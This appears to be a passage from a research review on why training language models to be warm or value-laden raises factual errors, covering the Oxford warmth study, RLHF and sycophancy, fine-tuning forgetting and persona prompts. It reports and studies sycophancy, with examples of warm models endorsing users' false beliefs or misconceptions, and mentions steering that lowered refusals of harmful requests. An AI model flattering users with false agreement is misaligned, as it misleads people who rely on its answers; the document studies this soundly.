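The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus the disinformation prompts from MASK, which the study calls Disinfo. Each question appeared once alone and once with each of eight added remarks, in which the user was sad, angry or happy, felt close to the model, looked up to it or down on it, or had much or little at stake. Each of these nine versions also had a counterpart in which the user stated a false belief.

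GPT-4o graded the answers and accepted any that contained the right information. In a sample, it agreed with two human graders on 90% and 86% of answers, while the humans agreed with each other on 96%. Its rate of disagreement with the humans is larger than some of the effects in the study. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink the difference between the warm and original models, but a grader that graded warm answers more harshly could inflate it.

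### How many more errors the warm models made

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for task and model. The original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, and errors rose by an average of 60% relative to those rates.

The abstract and the University of Oxford's press announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, give a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. Neither the article nor its earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), shows how the researchers arrived at that range. The range probably describes the worse combinations of model and added remark. The preprint lists the increase for each combination, averaged over the four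 tasks. The increases run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and about a third are 10 points or more, mostly from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. For an ordinary question with no added remark, about 7 points is the better estimate.

The same list shows how much the models differ. These are the extra errors of each warm model, in percentage points:

| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
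|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Across all five models, the user's sadness widened the average difference to 11.9 points. It hardly affected the original models. Qwen-32b, for example, answered 82.7% of plain questions correctly and 81.6% when the user was sad, but its warm version fell from 73.0% to 60.8%. This fits the hypothesis well, since people are especially reluctant to give bad news to someone who is struggling. However, sadness narrowed the difference for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

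Other user remarks fit this explanation less well. If warm models avoid contradicting users because their training text links warmth with protecting a relationship, they should also give worse answers to users who say they feel close to the model. On average, expressions of closeness, anger or happiness had no significant effect. When users expressed admiration for the model, the difference shrank to 5.24 points.

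### Sycophancy as a route to factual error

When users stated a false belief, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In the same analysis, the difference was 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points. Sycophancy in the strict sense therefore explains less than a third of the difference, even when users state a false belief.

Some of the other errors may be a looser kind of agreement, in which the model goes along with a misconception that the user suggests but doesn't endorse. Many TruthfulQA and Disinfo questions suggest misconceptions in this way. When the researchers asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified American documents as support.

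That explanation works less well for TriviaQA and MedQA, whose questions mostly don't suggest a wrong answer. Yet the error rate rose by the most percentage points on MedQA, while the largest relative increase was on Disinfo, where the rate started low. The medical questions concerned a user's relatives, so a warm model might have softened a frightening diagnosis, but the researchers did not test this.

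In one case, the warm GPT-4o was asked to name the deadliest war in which the United States took no part. It answered World War II, then added that the United States "played a significant role in it". The model clearly had the fact that ruled out its answer. It's hard to see how this mistake made the answer warmer, and training may have disrupted the model's answers in ways unrelated to pleasing the user.

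### What the checks rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors, beginning with a general loss of ability. Comparing individual models strengthens the MMLU evidence that training did not erase facts wholesale. Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions, yet it scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after training. Llama-8b, the only model whose MMLU score fell sharply, lost almost no accuracy on plain questions. The free-text errors and the lower MMLU score therefore probably had different causes. GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%, which was more than the margin of error.

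Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, changed by less than three points in every model. The warm models also refused about as many harmful requests as the originals, so weaker safeguards do not explain the errors. None of these tests can rule out that the warm models have trouble retrieving facts in open conversation.

The warm models' answers were also shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter answers tend to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. But the adjustment uses the length of the whole answer. If two of the five sentences in a warm answer are reassurance, it has less room for facts than a neutral answer of the same length.

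Leaving refusals out of the error rates creates another small uncertainty. The original Llama-70b declined to give 633 of about 14,000 medical answers, while the warm version declined 50. If the original was declining questions it would have got wrong, some of the warm model's extra errors came from attempting more questions. This could explain at most about four points of Llama-70b's increase in errors on MedQA, and none of Qwen-32b's, because the warm Qwen-32b declined slightly more often than the original.

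Ibrahim and colleagues' most important check was to train models to be cold instead of warm. They had GPT-4o make the warm replies direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least in these three models.

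It is less clear that warmth alone explains the difference. The instructions for the cold replies asked GPT-4o to deliver information "efficiently and clearly", so cold training may have taught the models to give facts as well as to be unfriendly. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose by 7.1 points after cold training, which suggests that the cold style helped. This benefit could have hidden some damage from fine-tuning itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the study had no version trained on the same conversations without a change of tone. The cold GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, and the check did not include Mistral-Small, the model with the largest loss on plain questions.

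Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth and conclude that warmth-related changes "probably" drive the errors. The University of Oxford's announcement states without qualification that warmth itself is the cause.

The last check gave the models the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, without any training. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. But Qwen-32b did become less accurate, and damage to its weights cannot explain that, because a prompt doesn't change them.

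The preprint's results for two models reveal a pattern that the averages hide. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and prompt | Question alone | With a false belief | Loss from the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b, original | 78.1 | 71.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama-70b, warm prompt | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-32b, original | 82.6 | 78.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-32b, warm prompt | 78.5 | 69.5 | 9.0 |

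The warm prompt made Llama-70b more accurate on plain questions and Qwen-32b less accurate, but in both models it increased the accuracy lost to a false belief. This is probably the study's best evidence for the narrower claim that warmth makes a model more likely to agree. The broader claim that warmth makes a model worse at facts does not hold for Llama-70b when the warmth comes from a prompt.

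How far these results apply to commercial chatbots is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare. But they trained their models on ordinary conversations, and the effect could be larger with the intimate ones that a companionship app might use. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect on accuracy.

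### Where the link could come from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the link between warmth and error. One is human writing, which was their original hypothesis. The study supports this only indirectly, because they did not measure how often warm replies in the training text left mistakes uncorrected.

Human raters may also reward warm answers over correct ones during preference training. This idea goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In existing preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

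Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference turns into factual error. In their idealised version of RLHF, training reweights each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* according to its reward *r*:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model's probability of giving the answer before this training, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0.5. After training with β = 1, it agrees 29% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency to agree with mistakes. Training would have little to amplify if the model almost never agreed beforehand.

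Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions that contained such a mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

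More recent evidence suggests that the raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with mistaken ones. They measured how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website voted. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators from five countries. The preference for validation was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not a mistake.

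The exceptions depended heavily on who was judging. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, judges in Chatbot Arena favoured validation by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so they could not say how much sycophancy each set would produce.

The warmth study trained models on example replies and used no raters. Raters could have affected its results only through the starting models, which developers had already turned into chat assistants. Repeating the warmth training on base models with no preference training would help separate the two explanations. If the errors still appeared, raters could not be the main cause.

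### Values other than warmth

Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues bears more directly on whether the meaning of a value causes the problem. They took 3,602 values from a study of real conversations between people and AI models and selected 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading guide for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony treated leaving errors uncorrected as part of the value, rewarding answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

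They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method VISA also uses, and rewarded answers that followed the guides. For each value, they trained a second copy with a guide that favoured the opposite. They then tested how often each model agreed with a claim it should have challenged. The models trained toward the 20 values did so 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained toward their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

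The consistency is more impressive than the size, because the researchers picked these values to show the effect. The test covered moral claims and users' opinions of themselves as well as facts, so it measured sycophancy rather than factual recall.

A value can also introduce errors without making the model agree with the user. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to edit medical replies to be "Empathic", "High Empathic" or "Extreme Empathic". The edited replies kept about the same share of the original facts at all three levels. But at the most extreme level, they nearly doubled in length, and the share of their content that the originals supported fell by 13 percentage points because the model added material they didn't support. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study wrote shorter answers than the original models did, so their errors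 probably arose differently.

A warm style may encourage agreement through its emotional intensity rather than its friendliness. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used activation steering to vary arousal, or how intense an emotion is, separately from valence, or how positive it is. As arousal increased, the models' agreement with users' stated opinions rose almost steadily. Changing valence also affected agreement, but not in a consistent direction. Training on enthusiastic reassurance, which is both positive and intense, changes both at once. However, the tests concerned opinions rather than facts, and higher arousal also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, which did not happen in the warmth study. Intensity is therefore unlikely to explain all of the warm models' errors.

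Bhattacharjee and colleagues also repeated their experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Training toward these values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A loss of accuracy after training for warmth therefore gives little reason to expect the same after training for tradition or power.

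## The view that any narrow fine-tuning damages recall

Nearly any training changes a model's weights, so a model that gets facts wrong after value training may have lost them for reasons unrelated to the value. On the third view, the model loses facts because the training data is narrow. A typical fine-tuning set holds a few hundred to a few thousand texts in one style or on one subject, and fitting the model to them would disturb its recall of facts that don't appear in them. If so, training on warm replies should do about as much damage as training on the same number of legal contracts.

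Most of the evidence comes from experiments that involve no values at all.

### More examples, fewer correct answers

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on short factual questions, such as which country a place is in. They trained the models on ten location-related topics, then tested them on new questions from those topics and from 14 others. Before training, they grouped the facts by how well each model already knew them. They measured this by having the model try to complete each fact 210 times, ten times in each of 21 wordings, and calculating the share of correct completions.

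Each model saw its examples once. Accuracy rose as the number of examples increased from 60 to 240, then usually fell with more. Llama-3-8B scored 8.86 points lower after training on 1,920 facts it had never completed than after training on 240 such facts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14%" comes from comparing training on those 1,920 facts with training on 240 that the model had completed 25–50% of the time, so it reflects differences in both the number of facts and their familiarity to the model.

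The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the Llama-3-8B models that Ye and colleagues later examined in detail. These figures differ somewhat from the averages over repeated runs.

| Correct completions of the training facts before training | Location topics, 240 examples | Location topics, 1,920 examples | Other topics, 240 examples | Other topics, 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
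| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 51.7 |

Training on more examples seriously harmed recall only when the model knew the training facts badly or not at all. When it knew them well, eight times as many examples slightly improved recall. The harm was also smaller on topics outside the training data, where no model lost more than about 3 points. Testing factual recall after value training resembles testing on those other topics, because a warm reply to someone asking for advice has little in common with a trivia question.

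Recall also suffered in a large model. After training on 1,920 facts it had never completed correctly, Llama-3-70B gave the right answer to 72% of the location questions it had originally known best, compared with 90% after training on facts it knew well.

### Tracing the damage to tokens and weights

To see what the extra examples changed, Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's prediction for the first token of an answer with the original model's. They used only questions that the original model had known well, and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

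$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token *i* and $p'_i$ is the original model's. The sum runs over the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens, and *D* is zero if both models give those tokens the same probabilities. The divergence shrank as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240. With more examples it grew, most of all after training on poorly known facts, and accuracy fell as it grew.

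Other work has found the same link outside factual questions. In *RL's Razor* (2025), how far a model diverged from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot, under both SFT and reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, and in some comparisons a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. If the link holds for values, a model should forget more facts when a value requires a large departure from its usual answers than when it requires a small one, whatever the values are.

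Ye and colleagues then ranked every weight by its relative change, $|new-old|/|old|$, and reset the most-changed ones to their original values. In the model trained on 1,920 never-completed facts, resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy on the location topics from 44.96% to 54.81%. Resetting 40% raised it to 55.44%, about the same as the model trained on 240 such facts. Resetting 60% reduced it to 1.48%.

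They conclude that up to 90% of the updates in fine-tuning add nothing to a model's knowledge. That percentage depends on their measure, which treats the doubling of a tiny weight the same as the doubling of a large one. The safe amount of resetting also varies. For the model trained on facts in the 50–75% group, resetting 40% of the weights cut accuracy to 6.92%. The experiment is good evidence that a minority of the weight changes caused most of the extra loss. It provides little evidence about whether the facts were erased or merely hard to retrieve, because restoring the old weights would fix either problem.

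### Hallucination as interference between similar facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that unfamiliar facts do so much harm because they interfere with facts the model has already stored. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not know. They then tested it on other facts it knew that were not in the training data. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out of the training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

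This last result rules out the strongest form of the third view. Fine-tuning on thousands of short questions in a single format, which is about as narrow as fine-tuning gets, left recall of well-known facts intact. But accuracy on facts the model knew only weakly fell from about 16% to about 5%, even though every training fact was familiar. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may suppress the more effortful retrieval that weakly stored facts need.

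To find out why unfamiliar facts cause forgetting, researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its score on real locations by 39 points, while learning a million identifiers lowered it by at most 4. This suggests that limited capacity alone doesn't explain the forgetting, because both sets should then have displaced about as many old facts.

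Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers, which gave them four levels of resemblance to real cities. They measured the resemblance inside the model before any fine-tuning, as a cosine similarity. With 10,000 new places per condition, forgetting rose in step with it:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real locations |
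|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They summarise the pattern in a forgetting law:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

Here *h* is a stored fact, and the margin $m_h$ is how far its correct answer outscored the nearest competitor before fine-tuning. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, *d* is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations, and *M* is the number of new facts. The overlap $\rho_{jh}$ is the dot product between the representations of new subject *j* and stored subject *h*, the same quantity that governs interference under superposition. The function *g* falls as its argument rises, so a stored fact is safer when its margin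 is large and more at risk as overlap accumulates. The overlaps are squared, so tripling all of them does as much harm as adding nine times as many facts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, while learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly changes it.

Kaplan and colleagues use the law to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much. Even for that purpose, their measured similarities cannot simply be substituted for ρ. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places would give at most 10,000. The law would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but the experiments found less.

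Their remedy is self-distillation. The model first trains for one epoch on familiar facts to learn the format, and the researchers freeze a copy of it. Training then continues on all the facts, with an added penalty when the model's predicted probabilities drift from the frozen copy's. Forgetting dropped from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty. Penalties on the weights worked much less well. LoRA left accuracy on the held-out facts at 81–83%, only slightly above the 78% of ordinary fine-tuning. When the model doesn't need to learn new facts, training only its attention layers also works. A model trained this way learned 1% of the unfamiliar facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

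Kaplan and colleagues also tried ordinary instruction data, which is closer to value training. They fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. After standard fine-tuning, the model scored 7.4 points below the best score that any run reached during training, but only 2.6 points below the original model, a difference of about six questions. After self-distillation, it scored 3.1 points above the original. General instruction tuning can therefore be fairly harmless to factual recall, at least in one small model.

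### Learning to assert what the model does not know

Training a model on facts it does not know could also do harm by teaching it to give confident answers without a basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this common conjecture in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied the share of facts it did not know, keeping the total number fixed.

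The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. A model trained only on unfamiliar facts got 37.5% of test questions right when the researchers stopped training at its best point, and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple formula described the results well:

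$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unfamiliar facts it has learned. If half the set is unfamiliar, a model that has learned all of the familiar half and a tenth of the unfamiliar half should score 40.1%. Once it has learned the whole set, it should score 36.4%.

For questions about relations that the training did not cover, the penalty on *u* was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Training on where places are could thus cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. They supported this by replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8% however long it trained, although it answered fewer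 than 60% of all the questions.

Kaplan and colleagues' results with random identifiers are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because learning a million unsupported answers should have thoroughly taught the model to guess. But a model might learn to guess only about strings that look like identifiers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. In its experiments with invented biographies, training on unfamiliar facts made the model attend less to the name in a question and rely more on the surrounding words. Errors spread mainly to questions that shared wording with the training examples, and less to questions with a similar meaning. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored attention to the name and removed much of the damage.

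Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on realistic data, using 3,468 answers that volunteers wrote for an open chatbot project. They split each answer into separate claims and had a stronger model write five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a correct answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. They then had the stronger model remove those that failed, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers.

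| Training data | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share of claims supported | Biographies: refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Unknown claims removed | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

These figures imply that false or unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. True claims fell by half, because the model declined to write about half of the people. The model hallucinated less but also recalled less, and Becker and colleagues warn against interpreting this as more accurate writing at equal coverage.

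A second experiment isolated the cause by varying only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. When all of these claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies had support. The figure fell to 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Nearly all of the drop had occurred by the 50% mixture, so the harm was not proportional to the number of unfamiliar claims. Refusals followed the same pattern, falling from 214 to 13 and then 4, even though all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. A moderate amount of unfamiliar material may be enough to teach a model that it should always answer, but the experiment covered only one model and three mixtures.

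### What this means for value data

Developers rarely check value-laden answers for facts that the model doesn't know. Some of the ChatGPT replies in the warmth study probably contained claims that the smaller models didn't have the knowledge to support. Answers expressing tradition might cite customs and dates, and those expressing security might cite crime figures. According to Kaplan and colleagues, training on such details would mostly harm recall of facts about similar things, so a test on unrelated trivia could miss the damage.

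Unfamiliar facts probably explain little of the accuracy loss in the warmth study. The warm and cold replies were meant to contain the same facts, yet the cold models mostly kept their accuracy. Training also lasted only two epochs, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts do harm late in training. But Ye and colleagues found large losses after a single epoch.

The style of the training text may also cause damage. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced forgetting to "confident conflicts", places in the training text where the model gives one token a very high probability but the text has a different one. In their example, a model that would produce "ball" has to learn "truncated icosahedron". Fitting such tokens takes large changes to the weights. When the researchers ignored tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both the model's uncertainty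 and the probability it gave them, forgetting nearly disappeared.

Warm rewriting could create many such conflicts, because a model that would confidently begin a correction with "No" has to be trained to begin with sympathy instead. But Diao and colleagues trained on mathematics, medicine and tool use, and the loss of knowledge varied widely. Training on mathematics lowered MMLU by 0.6 points in Qwen3-4B and by 12.9 in GLM4-9B. The softer version of their method, which gives less weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, recovered only 3.5 of those 12.9 points.

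A mismatch in style can also lower a model's score even when it has lost no knowledge. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions cut its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%. The researchers examined 300 questions that only the original model had got right, and in 77% of them the trained model's answer was too long or in the wrong format. A strict grader would similarly penalise a warm model for adding reassurance to a correct answer.

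Value-alignment data also rarely repeats the facts that researchers later test. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked 43 pairs of biomedical terms and identifiers that a model knew before fine-tuning. The model forgot pairs left out of the training data faster than pairs that the data repeated.

### Predictions that separate the three views

The third view is compatible with facts and values sharing parameters. Kaplan and colleagues themselves explain the loss of recall by interference in shared weights. The views differ on whether values play any special part in that interference, so they predict different results when an experimenter changes only the value.

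| Change to the experiment | If facts and values compete | If the value brings the errors | If narrow training does the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral replies replace value-laden ones | Less harm | Much less harm | Equal harm |
| Training aims at the opposite value | Similar harm | Less harm, or none | Equal harm |
| A prompt induces the value, without training | No stored facts lost | Similar errors, perhaps fewer | No harm |
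| Unfamiliar facts are absent from the value data | Little difference | Little difference | Less harm |

The results for the cold models and the drop in Qwen-32b's accuracy under a warm prompt count against this view. However, Shi and colleagues found comparable losses after training on conversations with no added warmth, which supports it. They attribute these losses to the mismatch between long conversations and single test questions.

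The first prediction is hard to test because two training sets of equal length can change a model by different amounts. Most chat models already write in a fairly neutral tone, so neutral replies may be close to what the model would write anyway and change its weights much less than warm replies do. If a neutral control did less harm, the result would therefore fit the third view as well as the second. A fair comparison would have to match how far each model's answers moved from the original model's, as well as the number of examples.

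## The view that the facts remain stored but go unused

The fourth view is that value steering leaves a model's facts in place but makes them harder to retrieve or less likely to appear in an answer. The strongest argument for this view is that a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If a model gets a fact wrong only while the prompt is present, it must still have the fact stored, and the prompt must have disrupted retrieval or led the model to state something else. The drop in Qwen-32b's accuracy under a warmth prompt is one example.

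The argument covers every loss that a prompt causes. It doesn't cover training, which changes the weights and could in principle both erase facts and keep the model from using facts it still stores.

### Personas that lower test scores

Most of the evidence about prompts concerns personas, the roles a prompt assigns to a model. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. Eight personas were experts in areas like mathematics, coding and writing. The other four were behavioural roles, including a critic and a safety monitor. Each persona came in three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

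On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone, because the other models' scores are too low for all six to average 71.6%. The losses varied widely among the five models with full results. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, with a persona matched to each subject area. The last column shows accuracy with the researchers' remedy, a gated adapter.

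| Model | No persona | Expert persona | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 52.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models tuned more heavily to follow system prompts lose more points. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4 points, while Llama, which they rank as the most heavily tuned of the ordinary chat models, lost 22.1. The two R1 models, which learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, fit this pattern less well. The one built on Llama lost 2.6 points and the one built on Qwen lost 18.2.

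Llama's result is also hard to interpret as a loss of access to facts. With the "helpful assistant" persona, its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but it fell by only 6.2 points on the miscellaneous subjects. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D instead of having the models write answers, so the persona may have made Llama favour one letter regardless of the question. Deleting Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points.

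Hu and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that a persona makes the model follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They did not examine the models' internals to test this. Their experiment is strong evidence that a prompt can lower a knowledge score, but much weaker evidence of how it does so.

The personas also brought benefits. The longest safety-monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 53.2% to 70.9%. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations from 1 to 10, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, most of all in extracting information from a text (0.65). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. Each category has only ten questions, so the smaller changes could easily be noise.

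### A gate that turns the persona off

The remedy, called PRISM, trains the persona's useful behaviour into a LoRA adapter and adds a small gate that controls whether the adapter is used for each query. The model first generates queries that might suit each persona, then answers each one with and without the persona. It compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times. The adapter learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona prompt. The gate learns to predict whether the persona would win, using only the query's representation after the model's first layer. If it predicts a loss, the model answers without the adapter.

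On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73–78% of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and the average refusal rate on three safety tests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. The same training without a gate lowered MMLU accuracy to 67.4%. But the gated adapter lost some of the persona's benefit, as prompting Qwen with the persona had raised the refusal rate to 67.3%. In Llama, a persona prompt raised the refusal rate from 52.9% to 62.0%, while the gated adapter left it at 52.9%.

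The gate protects factual recall by sending factual questions to a model without the persona, so its success doesn't show that one model can keep a persona and full recall at the same time. A user who wants a sympathetic answer to a medical question needs both in the same reply, but the gate can provide only one.

### Why another large test found little effect

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested personas on six commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The questions were the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

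Expert personas did not reliably improve scores, even when the expertise matched the question. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved on MMLU-Pro with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 percentage points with an engineering expert. Personas with little knowledge often lowered scores. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, as a young child and as "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese", though the young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points.

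Both studies found that expert personas generally don't make models more accurate. Their results conflict on whether such personas do harm, and at least three differences between the studies could explain why.

The most obvious difference is that Hu and colleagues used small open models, while the Wharton team used commercial ones. Two of the commercial models, o3-mini and o4-mini, reason before they answer, which may offset any trouble retrieving facts.

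The tests also measure different things. MMLU depends heavily on recall, and Hu and colleagues read the answer directly from the probabilities of four letters. GPQA questions often require several steps of reasoning, and the Wharton models wrote out their answers. The Wharton tests were also less precise. The engineering expert's gain of 8.9 points had a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 14.8, so a loss of 3.6 points, like Qwen's with the shortest persona, could easily have gone undetected.

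Finally, the prompts differ. The Wharton personas were a sentence or two long, and longer personas reduced performance more in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The Wharton baseline on GPQA also used a system prompt that described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", which is itself a mild persona.

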